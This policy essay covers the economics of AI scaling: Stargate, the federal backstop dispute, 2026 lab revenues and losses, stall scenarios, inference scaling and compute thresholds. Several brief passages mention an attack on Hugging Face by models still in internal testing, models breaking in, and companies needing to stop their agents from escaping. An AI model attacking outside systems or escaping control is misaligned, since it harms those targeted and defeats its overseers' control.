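If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, each equal step in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the one before. An investor who funds every step needs the value of the steps to grow about as fast. Lehane addressed this by adding that OpenAI believed the value of these steps to society and the economy was "super-exponential", meaning that it rises by a larger factor each time, but that belief does not come from a scaling law.

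Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and earns $300 million, net of running costs, before a better model replaces it. The table shows three further tenfold increases in training spending, each of which cuts prediction error by 11% under the 2020 scaling law.

| Cost of training | Fall in prediction error since the first run | Earnings if they triple at each step | Earnings if they grow tenfold |
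|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | – | $300 million | $300 million |
| $1 billion | 11% | $900 million | $3 billion |
| $10 billion | 21% | $2.7 billion | $30 billion |
| $100 billion | 29% | $8.1 billion | $300 billion |

The prediction error falls by the same amount in both cases. But if earnings only triple, the second run loses money and the last one recovers 8% of its cost. An investor can't tell which column applies without knowing how much useful ability each step adds and what customers will pay for it.

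Falling prices make the answer less certain. Lehane wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. After such a fall, a developer must sell 150 times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. He expected cheaper AI to bring much more use, which is plausible, but a rival who can take the returns, as the second step of the argument assumes, can also undercut the price.

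### Stargate and the "electron gap"

The largest project to come out of this reasoning is Stargate, which President Trump announced at the White House in January 2025. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately, and promises jobs, American leadership and a benefit to national security. The money was private despite the White House announcement, and GZERO Media's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* names SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX as backers alongside OpenAI.

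By October 2025 OpenAI had announced sites with nearly 7 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity and expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of the year. The cost works out at about $50 billion per GW.

In a second letter to the White House that month, Lehane (2025) argued that electricity was now the limit. China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW, a difference he called the "electron gap". He asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. He also asked Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, and wanted faster permits and a national reserve of copper, aluminium and other materials.

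The gap is real but is a poor measure of who will lead in AI. Most new power plants serve homes and factories, and a solar farm produces much less electricity over a year than a gas plant with the same capacity. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Lehane explained that the 100 GW would also meet ordinary demand and replace old plants, so the target was as much a general energy policy as a request for power for AI.

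Lehane also cited an internal OpenAI estimate that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to US economic growth over three years. The $1 trillion is itself about 3% of a year's US output. Growth from construction can't show that the investment was worth making, because construction counts towards output whether or not the finished building ever earns a return.

### What governments took up

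The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, included quicker environmental reviews for data centres and their power supply, federal land to build on, and a stronger grid. OpenAI had asked for faster permits and exemptions from environmental review, but it shouldn't get much of the credit. Just Security lists Anthropic, Google and several research institutes among the others who submitted proposals. The administration also influenced OpenAI, since OpenAI's Lehane had presented some of his financing requests as support for ideas the administration already had.

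By the time of the October letter, the government had extended the tax credit for chip factories, though not to data centres. The Department of Energy had also proposed standard rules for connecting very large electricity users to the grid.

The European Union also adopted the argument, but planned to spend less. In November 2026 Xinhua reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had told EU leaders of plans for seven large AI computing centres, called "gigafactories", costing about €30 billion. At Stargate's cost per gigawatt, that money would buy roughly 0.7 GW, well under half of what OpenAI had in 2025. If compute decides who leads, the gigafactories are far too small to put Europe in front. They make more sense as a way to keep European researchers and companies from depending entirely on American data centres.

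### The dispute over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for the company's spending on data centres. In remarks quoted by Egypt Independent, she said that a guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing and lets a company borrow more against the same equity.

Suppose a $10 billion data centre has such a guarantee, but demand is lower than expected and the building and its chips turn out to be worth only $4 billion.

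| | Without a guarantee | With a federal guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and interest rate | $6 billion at 9% | $8 billion at 5% |
| Owners' money | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Interest per year | $540 million | $400 million |
| Owners lose | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Lenders lose | $2 billion | Nothing |
| Taxpayers lose | Nothing | $4 billion |

The guarantee halves the owners' potential loss and leaves lenders with no reason to check whether the project is sound. It also fits poorly with the first step of the developers' argument, because if financial returns were as predictable as prediction error, private lenders would readily finance data centres at a low rate. A government could still have reasons to help, such as a military benefit that no investor can charge for, but those reasons don't come from scaling laws.

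Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that the word had clouded her point. Sam Altman went further the next day, writing "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). Yet the March submission had supported government "offtake and guarantees" for AI infrastructure, along with loans and tax credits to make lending safer. Offtake means a promise to buy, so some of this support would have guaranteed customers rather than debt. Altman's statement may be accurate about what OpenAI wanted for its own data centers, but the company had asked for public money to reduce the industry's financial risk.

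In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to rescue it. She overstated one piece of evidence by describing the October letter as a request for loan guarantees that could prop up data centres. Those guarantees were for manufacturers of things like transformers and copper. The March submission is better evidence for her claim.

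David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that "if one fails, others will take its place" (ITPro). He still wanted to make permits and power generation easier (CNBC, 2025). Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, agreed that technology companies, unlike banks, are allowed to fail.

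Both replies deal with the failure of one company. They are less reassuring if all the companies fail together because they shared a mistaken belief about the returns from scale. Sacks's point also weakens the developers' appeal to national rivalry, because a bankrupt company's chips and engineers would mostly stay in the United States.

### Revenue, losses and commitments in late 2026

A year later, customers were paying far more for AI than sceptics had expected. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's was $16.95 billion, up 1,127% in a year. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of that revenue came from customers who pay by the token, so it reflects actual use.

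Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made an operating profit that quarter. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports OpenAI's losses, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's results.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | Nearly $7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
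| Operating result, second quarter | $10.1 billion loss | $974 million profit |
| Operating result, third quarter | $10.9 billion loss | $567 million loss |
| Valuation sought | $1.25 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

OpenAI's loss for each dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 in three months, though its total loss still grew. Anthropic was close to breaking even, but Rijo puts its commitments to buy compute at $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand, enough for about 15% of that. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for these contracts. Its revenue was growing 147% a quarter in the spring and 46% in the summer, so Anthropic could reach that level quickly or fall seriously short.

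Demand also moves quickly between companies. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits OpenAI's rebound to its newer models and business products, and The Straits Times also credits aggressive price cuts. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic grew more slowly partly because customers disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. This supports the claim that developers who fall behind lose their returns to rivals. It also means a developer can spend tens of billions of dollars on compute and still lose customers.

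The revenue is weaker evidence for making training runs ever larger. At the rental prices used earlier, most of Anthropic's 2026 models cost under $139 million each to train, so most of the models that brought in $17 billion in three months were not giant.

### Whether developers are short of compute

The developers who asked for a national building programme were using a fairly small part of the AI compute that already existed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The total was probably still below half with the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta included. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos and adverts, generating images, and running other companies' models.

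A developer can therefore grow for a while by outbidding other users. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. Rental prices for AI chips still rose about 30% that year, as one would expect if compute was scarce.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep outbidding others for compute for long. If together they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their share of the hardware each year while the total triples, they will have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the whole industry, which was already spending close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple would then require spending to more than double annually, and expects this to be feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The request for help with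 power and permits is easier to justify as preparation for that point than as a response to a shortage of chips in 2025.

### Self-interest and truth

OpenAI benefits when officials believe that scaling is predictable and that China will take whatever America does not build. Senator Warren's office (2026) described the company as "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public pay for its failure. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* called the backstop episode "speedrunning a bubble". These criticisms are a good reason not to take OpenAI at its word, but they don't show that its claims about scaling and China are false.

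The defenders' reply that developers are risking their own money is only partly true. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the money at risk therefore belongs to those five companies, their shareholders and their lenders. Their spending is good evidence that they sincerely believe in the returns, but the investors who laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s sincerely believed in theirs too.

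The better defence is that the models did improve. The claim that scaling laws are precise helped OpenAI raise money, and independent research broadly supports it for prediction error. The claim that each step in intelligence is worth much more than the last was just as useful to the company. Revenue in 2026 gives that claim some support, but given the losses, nobody has yet shown that it holds at the scale of the spending.

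Lehane's warning that investment would go to China if the United States failed to act has held up worst. In late 2026, investors were discussing valuations above a trillion dollars for both OpenAI and Anthropic, while DeepSeek's second funding round raised about $15 billion. These figures can't refute a warning that was conditional on American inaction, but they give little sign that investors were ever about to move their money to China.

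How much a government could lose if demand for AI falls depends on what it provides. A new transmission line can carry power to other customers for decades, but a loan guarantee for a data centre leaves taxpayers liable for debt on a building full of chips that newer ones will soon outclass.

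## What would change if scaling stalled

Investors and governments that pay for ever larger data centres are betting that all four claims in the scaling hypothesis hold, but any one of the claims could fail alone. Loss could stop falling, or it could keep falling without bringing new abilities. Ideas or data could come to matter more than compute in determining who leads. Companies could also run out of money, power or data. People call all of these a plateau, but each would require a different response.

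### Four kinds of stall

| What happens | Timelines | Compute thresholds | Lead of the top companies | Trust in people who warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stops falling | Longer, unless later training makes up for it | Still find the largest models, but these bring fewer new dangers | Shrinks as followers reach the same loss | Falls if products stop improving |
| Ability stops following loss | Longer | Lose their link to danger | Shrinks, since extra spending buys little | Falls furthest, since the predicted abilities never appear |
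| Compute stops deciding who leads | Shorter or longer | Miss dangerous models | Depends on who has the best ideas | Changes little while AI keeps improving |
| Money, power or data run out | Longer | Keep working, with fewer new models to cover | Lasts until rivals have as many chips | Falls, especially if AI shares crash |

If loss reached a floor, a company could multiply its compute by ten without improving its model's predictions. At the pace of the early 2020s, a rival with a fifth as much compute would reach the same floor about eight months later. The leader's extra chips would then give it no advantage in pretraining.

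If models stopped becoming more capable as their loss fell, developers would report improvements in prediction that customers couldn't notice. Investors would have little reason to pay for the next training run, so compute would probably stop growing soon afterwards.

If compute stopped growing, advanced AI would arrive later, but progress would continue. When physical compute grows fourfold a year and better methods triple efficiency each year, effective compute increases 10,000-fold in 3.7 years. If physical compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, that increase would take 8.4 years. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, because researchers had no larger runs to test them on, it would take 23 years.

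Kokotajlo expects money to run short around 2030. He roughly estimates that the largest training run cost a few million dollars in 2020 and a few hundred times as much in 2025. Another increase of that size would bring the cost to $500 billion in 2030, which he thinks technology companies could not afford. If AI has not transformed the economy by then, he expects progress to taper off.

### The plateau reports of 2024 and 2025

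In November 2024, news reports suggested that the leading developers were getting smaller gains from larger models. *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, collected the main claims. Researchers at OpenAI said its new model, Orion, was not reliably better than its predecessor at tasks such as coding. Their colleague Noam Brown warned that more advanced models could become too expensive to develop. Google's Gemini had missed internal expectations, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

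These reports described different problems. Orion's weakness at coding was evidence against the capability claim, while Brown's warning was about money. Sutskever could have meant either that loss had stopped falling or that lower loss no longer improved ability much.

The Center for AI Policy objected that nobody outside the companies knew how much more compute the disappointing models had received. It also pointed out that Sutskever could not match his rivals' spending, so he had an interest in saying that clever approaches mattered more. Both objections were reasonable, but they showed only that the evidence for a stall was weak.

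OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The figures it published 21 months later give some support to both sides. The larger model was better than GPT-4o, but its loss was only 3% lower. Under the 2020 scaling law, that reduction takes about 1.9 times the effective compute. In April 2025, o3 outperformed GPT-4.5 without a comparable fall in loss.

After GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, some of them turned to the view of AI as "normal technology". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had set out this view that April in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned these readers that they might not have understood it. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and their view depends on people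 adopting AI slowly rather than on models being weak.

The disappointment did not last long. In January 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, as "an inflection point" after which models could suddenly solve many harder coding problems.

The two safety-minded groups that responded to the 2024 reports reached different conclusions. The Center for AI Policy thought that, if the reports were right, superintelligence would probably arrive in the mid-2030s instead of 2027 or 2028. It still wanted Congress to pass safety laws immediately, because it thought the extra years would barely be enough to prepare. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, put more weight on the new reasoning models in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*. It questioned whether the EU's compute threshold was still sufficient and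 recommended research on models' written reasoning, which might reveal deception.

Despite doubts about scaling, legislators mostly continued to base AI regulation on compute. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in the month GPT-5 came out, and Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a month later. Both laws used compute thresholds.

OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again in 2026, and thezvi dates the recovery to GPT-5.3. Raschka says pretraining never plateaued and was just "boring" compared with reinforcement learning. That is too generous to OpenAI, but if gw is right about the cause, its progress stalled because the company failed to scale up rather than because the method had reached a limit.

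The press was right that OpenAI's pretraining was in trouble, but that trouble was a poor guide to AI progress overall. As nostalgebraist noted, capability growth sped up in 2024, just as the reports of a plateau appeared. Anyone who moved a forecast to the mid-2030s because of those reports had to move it back within two years. Because capabilities kept improving, the episode can't show how officials would respond to a real stall.

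### Ord on the move from training to inference

A company that gains little from larger pretraining runs can use its compute for longer reasoning instead. Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this would upset many plans for governing AI. He used a rough formula for the trade-off, counting compute in orders of magnitude:

effective orders of magnitude = pretraining + 0.7 × inference

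By this formula, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its training compute would still be below both the EU and American thresholds. In practice, many ways of using extra inference compute stop helping long before that point, and they help most when someone can check the answer.

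The effects depend on how companies use inference compute. Suppose they use it mainly to serve customers, and each copy of a new model needs 100 times more compute to run. A company with enough chips for a million copies could then run only 10,000, so the model's release would have less immediate effect. Work that would have cost $1 an hour might cost $100, which is more than many people earn. Researchers could study a human-level system, and politicians could see it, before it was cheap enough to replace workers.

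If a model needed a lot of computing power at inference to perform well, thieves would gain less from copying it, since they would still have to pay to run it. Open-weight models would be less useful and less dangerous for the same reason. But governments would find it harder to monitor developers, because companies can spread inference over many small data centres, whereas a training run works best in one place.

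If companies use inference inside training, progress could speed up instead. A model can reason at length to produce better answers, and the company can train the next model to give those answers directly. DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero learned this way:

1. A neural network suggested good moves and estimated who would win.
2. A search program used the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which produced stronger play.
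3. Training adjusted the network to predict that stronger play without the search.
4. The improved network went back into the search, and the cycle began again.

Within 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had passed the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its rating with search was about 5,200, while the best human players had ratings in the low 3,000s. Ord did not know whether language models could improve like this or would soon reach a limit. Unlike Go, which has a clear winner, many real tasks have no agreed way to score an answer.

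Outsiders would also know less, because a company could use inference this way to keep improving a model internally without releasing it. Ord therefore wanted companies to disclose their current abilities and immediate plans for greater ones. The attack on Hugging Face by models still in internal testing supports this recommendation. His expectation that open-weight models would matter less has held up less well, since DeepSeek's were only about eight months behind the frontier in 2026.

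### How far reinforcement learning can go

In October 2025 Ord estimated that reinforcement learning turns compute into ability very inefficiently. He began with two OpenAI charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Later figures that included o3 fitted this estimate.

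Ord combined this result with earlier estimates of the trade-off between training and inference. The table shows how much compute must increase for a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

| Where the extra compute goes | Increase needed |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 times |
| Inference | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 times |

Companies had still been able to scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute, because they had started with so little of it. Ord's example assumes that it added 1% to the compute for o1's pretraining. Using ten times as much for o3 would then have raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. But xAI suggested in July 2025 that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had used about as much compute as pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded that the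 gains available for little extra training compute were nearly over and that companies would have to rely on longer reasoning, which takes more compute every time someone uses the model.

A comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, suggested that reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in scale, and that if the resulting acceleration stopped soon, it would have moved METR's time-horizon trend forward by less than a year.

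Neither slowdown had appeared in METR's time horizons by November 2026. Ord's estimate could still be right about the methods of 2025. He based it on a few charts, mostly for one contest, and did not allow for better practice tasks or training methods. He also thought pretraining had stalled, but it recovered and gave reinforcement learning better models to start from.

Rising inference costs could also hide a slowdown. A commenter on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of tasks they can complete. If it did, companies would be paying more per hour of work to complete longer tasks, and the trend would end when customers refused to pay.

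### Caputo's pretraining frontier

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers what regulators should do if larger pretraining runs stop yielding worthwhile gains while other kinds of progress continue. Caputo defines the pretraining frontier as the highest general ability that developers can reach with available resources by scaling pretraining alone.

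Data might set that limit. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, at a time when leading models used around 15 trillion. If developers increase data and model size in equal proportion, 20 times the data supports 400 times the compute, enough for a little over four years of fourfold annual growth. Good text could run out much sooner. Ord cites court documents indicating that Meta trained Llama 3 on pirated books because it could not reach GPT-4's level without them.

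If the leading AI companies could not get far beyond the current frontier, others would catch up. Caputo expected the leaders to need fewer chips for pretraining, which would make chips cheaper. He also expected some of their researchers to leave and start rival companies. Investors might spread their money over many risky companies instead of giving billions to one. Regulators could no longer predict a model's abilities from its training inputs or focus on a few rich developers. Export controls would also achieve less, since chips would be easier to obtain and less important.

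Caputo's proposals would help regulators cover more companies with limited staff. Regulators could track the main routes to progress, such as reinforcement learning, instead of every developer, and monitor similar models as a group. They could also offer free automated tests leading to a safety accreditation, which a small company could use to attract customers or lower its insurance costs. Caputo was more doubtful about restricting ideas, because DeepSeek had reproduced much of o1 within months.

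DeepSeek's success is the best evidence for Caputo's prediction of a crowded frontier. The rest of the prediction has not come true. AI chips became more expensive to rent in 2026 because companies also need them for reinforcement learning and for serving customers. Caputo had allowed for this, noting that inference could become the new bottleneck and preserve large companies' advantage.

### Policies that hold up in a stall

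| Policy | Loss stops falling | Ability stops following loss | Compute stops deciding who leads | Growth in compute ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Security at AI companies | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Resilience | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Compute thresholds | Weaker | Little use | Little use | Useful |
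| Chip export controls | Weaker | Little use | Little use | Useful for a time |
| Limits on pretraining loss | Little use | Little use | Useful | Useful while methods improve |
| Public support for larger training runs | Little use | Little use | Weaker | Cannot keep up the pace |

The four policies at the top address harm from existing models as well as future ones. A company can report a break-in by its model without knowing whether the next model will be better. Testers would still find new dangers after a stall, because users learn to get more out of old models with better tools and longer reasoning. Security would lose some of its value if most of a model's cost moved to inference, but companies would still need to keep their own agents from escaping.

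The policies lower down have some value if scaling continues, and a government need not drop them because of one disappointing model. But it should be able to replace them quickly. For example, a legislature that puts incident reporting and a compute threshold in the same law could apply the reporting duty to models below the threshold too, so that the duty would still apply if the threshold failed.

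### Resilience and the risk of losing credibility

Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by repairing software quickly or improving ventilation against airborne diseases. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They see getting AI systems to pursue the right goals as only one of many defences.

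They reach this view without predicting a stall. They think that advanced AI will transform society, but that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology improves. They also think existing institutions are important for stability but need serious reform. Better defences against hacking or disease would help no matter which company or country built a dangerous model, or how much compute it used.

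However, slow organisational change also makes resilience harder to build. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI system may take just as long to replace software that AI can attack, while a criminal group can move faster. Resilience also offers less protection against an AI that has already gained control of important institutions. These are reasons to start early and keep other defences. A slowdown in AI would make resilience more effective by giving slow organisations time to catch up.

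Some people concerned about AI safety worry that they could not use such a slowdown well. If advanced AI had not arrived by 2030, critics could call the warnings another moral panic, and politicians would feel less urgency. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, has pointed out that many AI safety donors' wealth rises and falls with AI shares. A crash could cut the field's funding just as public opinion turned against it.

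SB 53 became law during the debate over whether AI had plateaued, but AI was still visibly improving at the time, so its passage gives only limited reassurance that safety laws would keep their support if scaling stalled. Safety groups can reduce the risk of losing that support by stating which of their proposals depend on a forecast. A campaign for new laws on the grounds that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 loses its main argument if it hasn't arrived by 2028, while a campaign for companies to report break-ins by their models can cite the attack on Hugging Face whether or not scaling continues.

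## What would change if progress needed less compute

If progress came to need much less compute, governments would have less time than they had planned for, and tools that count chips or operations would miss more of the AI development that matters. A stall in progress would give governments more time than planned.

Progress could need less compute in two ways. Reproducing an existing ability may take less compute each year, so that more people can afford it. Researchers may also need little compute to discover better methods, so that a shortage of chips hardly slows them. The compute needed to reproduce a given ability has been falling for more than a decade, and people disagree mainly about how fast. The evidence on whether discovery needs little compute is more limited and mixed. The distinction matters because a fixed compute threshold fails when abilities take less compute to reproduce,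 while limits on research compute fail if discovery needs little of it.

### How fast existing abilities get cheaper

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates an eight-month doubling time for effective compute, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, based on 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. The estimate relies on a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of data becomes more valuable every year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

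That rate adds up to a saving of about 22,000-fold in compute, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates where it came from. The researchers retrained a small modern model with improvements removed. They also compared it with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and that transformers replaced after 2017. At small scale, all the changes they tested reduced compute 7.9-fold when combined, compared with 21.7-fold if their separate savings are multiplied. At a harder loss target, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose to 29-fold.

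When extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, the total reduction in compute was 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training data a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters.

This breakdown matters for any threshold set today because developers already use transformers and can't save compute by switching to them again. The other gains came to less than tenfold from 2017 to 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. The true rate is probably higher, because the experiments left out better training data and everything discovered since 2023, including reasoning training.

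Newer estimates are indeed higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and fitted

capability score = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b rises as methods improve. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. Their average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The uncertainty is very large. One LLaMA family gives fourfold and another twentyfold, and the full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions sixfold but uses threefold to be cautious.

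Some estimates of how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls are higher still, at 16- to 60-fold a year. Critics point out that newer models may have trained on material resembling the tests, and that many reason at length, which moves some of the computation from training to use. One critic also suspected that a few inefficient older models had inflated the rate, but the median stayed at 16-fold without them. The same critic agreed that threefold was too low for matching existing models. *GATE* (2025) suggests that the rates might differ because new methods may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they extend the frontier.

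If efficiency triples every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^25 in about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). The table applies the same arithmetic to the other rates, starting from the $139 million rental cost used earlier and keeping chip prices fixed.

| Yearly saving | Basis | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Tested gains since the transformer | 5.7 years | $62 million |
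| 3-fold | Epoch AI's earlier estimate | 2.1 years | $15 million |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | $4 million |
| 16-fold | Low estimate for catching up | 10 months | $0.5 million |

Lowering the American threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would therefore offset about two years of progress at a threefold annual rate, and less than one year at the fastest rate.

### Why the largest developers still get there first

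Better methods help large developers as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets everyone reach a higher level for the same money. To illustrate the access effect, it reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

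Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, that efficiency triples each year, and that each developer's compute stays fixed. A developer with 10^26 FLOP could train such a model in one year, a developer with 10^25 in 3.1 years, and a university group with 10^23 in 7.3 years. By then the largest developer would still be using 1,000 times as much compute as the university group, and would probably have found abilities that the group couldn't yet reach.

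Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". That period is longer if those developers raise their spending faster than others or keep their methods secret, and shorter if performance approaches a ceiling, because followers keep improving while the leaders can't. If a developer publishes a model's parameters or someone steals them, the cost of training no longer limits who can use the model.

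Some dangerous abilities may also never need a large training run. Training DeepMind's AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Anthropic's modest training compute suggests that the company reached the frontier partly through methods its rivals lacked. New abilities may therefore appear first at the developer with the best methods, even if another developer has a larger training run.

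### How much compute past discoveries took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimating the total operations in each original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. All the experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 could do that much arithmetic in 28 hours, for $56.

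If regulators had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, either limit would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. Both would have allowed the transformer, which produced most of the measured savings. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some of these required many chips at once for a short test.

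However, among innovations that took a significant amount of compute to discover, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median requirement in 2028 will be around 10^24 FLOP, three times what GPT-3 took to train.

Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. The larger tests matter because a method's value may show only at large scale, as with Davidson's hypothetical network design, so finding out whether a method is worth using can take a lot of compute even if inventing it took little.

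### Whether more researchers can replace more experiments

How far AI could speed up AI research on a fixed stock of chips depends on the same question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research labour replaces research compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute, but if it is above one, enough researchers can make up for any shortage.

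"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and staff was 2.58 when compute was measured as a raw quantity. It was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when compute was measured by the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Compute became cheaper, but models grew so much that each of these large experiments became more expensive.

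The table shows what these results would mean for the pace of research, assuming labour and compute matter equally at the start. The middle row is the formula Cotra used. The last column shows the effect of cutting research compute from 64% of a company's total to 15%, as in Larsen and Dean's plan, while keeping the number of researchers the same.

| Elasticity | Ten times the labour, same compute | Same labour, compute cut from 64% to 15% |
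|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 23% of the old pace |
| 1 | 3.2 times the old pace | 48% |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the old pace | 57% |

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct data on research compute for most of them. They assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data. This makes the near-zero estimate especially unreliable, and they do not claim to know which version is correct.

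Evidence from 2026 suggests that the need for compute to run experiments slows AI research but does not stop it from accelerating. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) guesses that in April AI had sped up engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI by 1.6 times, but overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, partly because AI did not increase the compute available for experiments. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before suggests that this limit had not yet held the company back much. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that a shortage of compute would not stop such an acceleration until its late stages.

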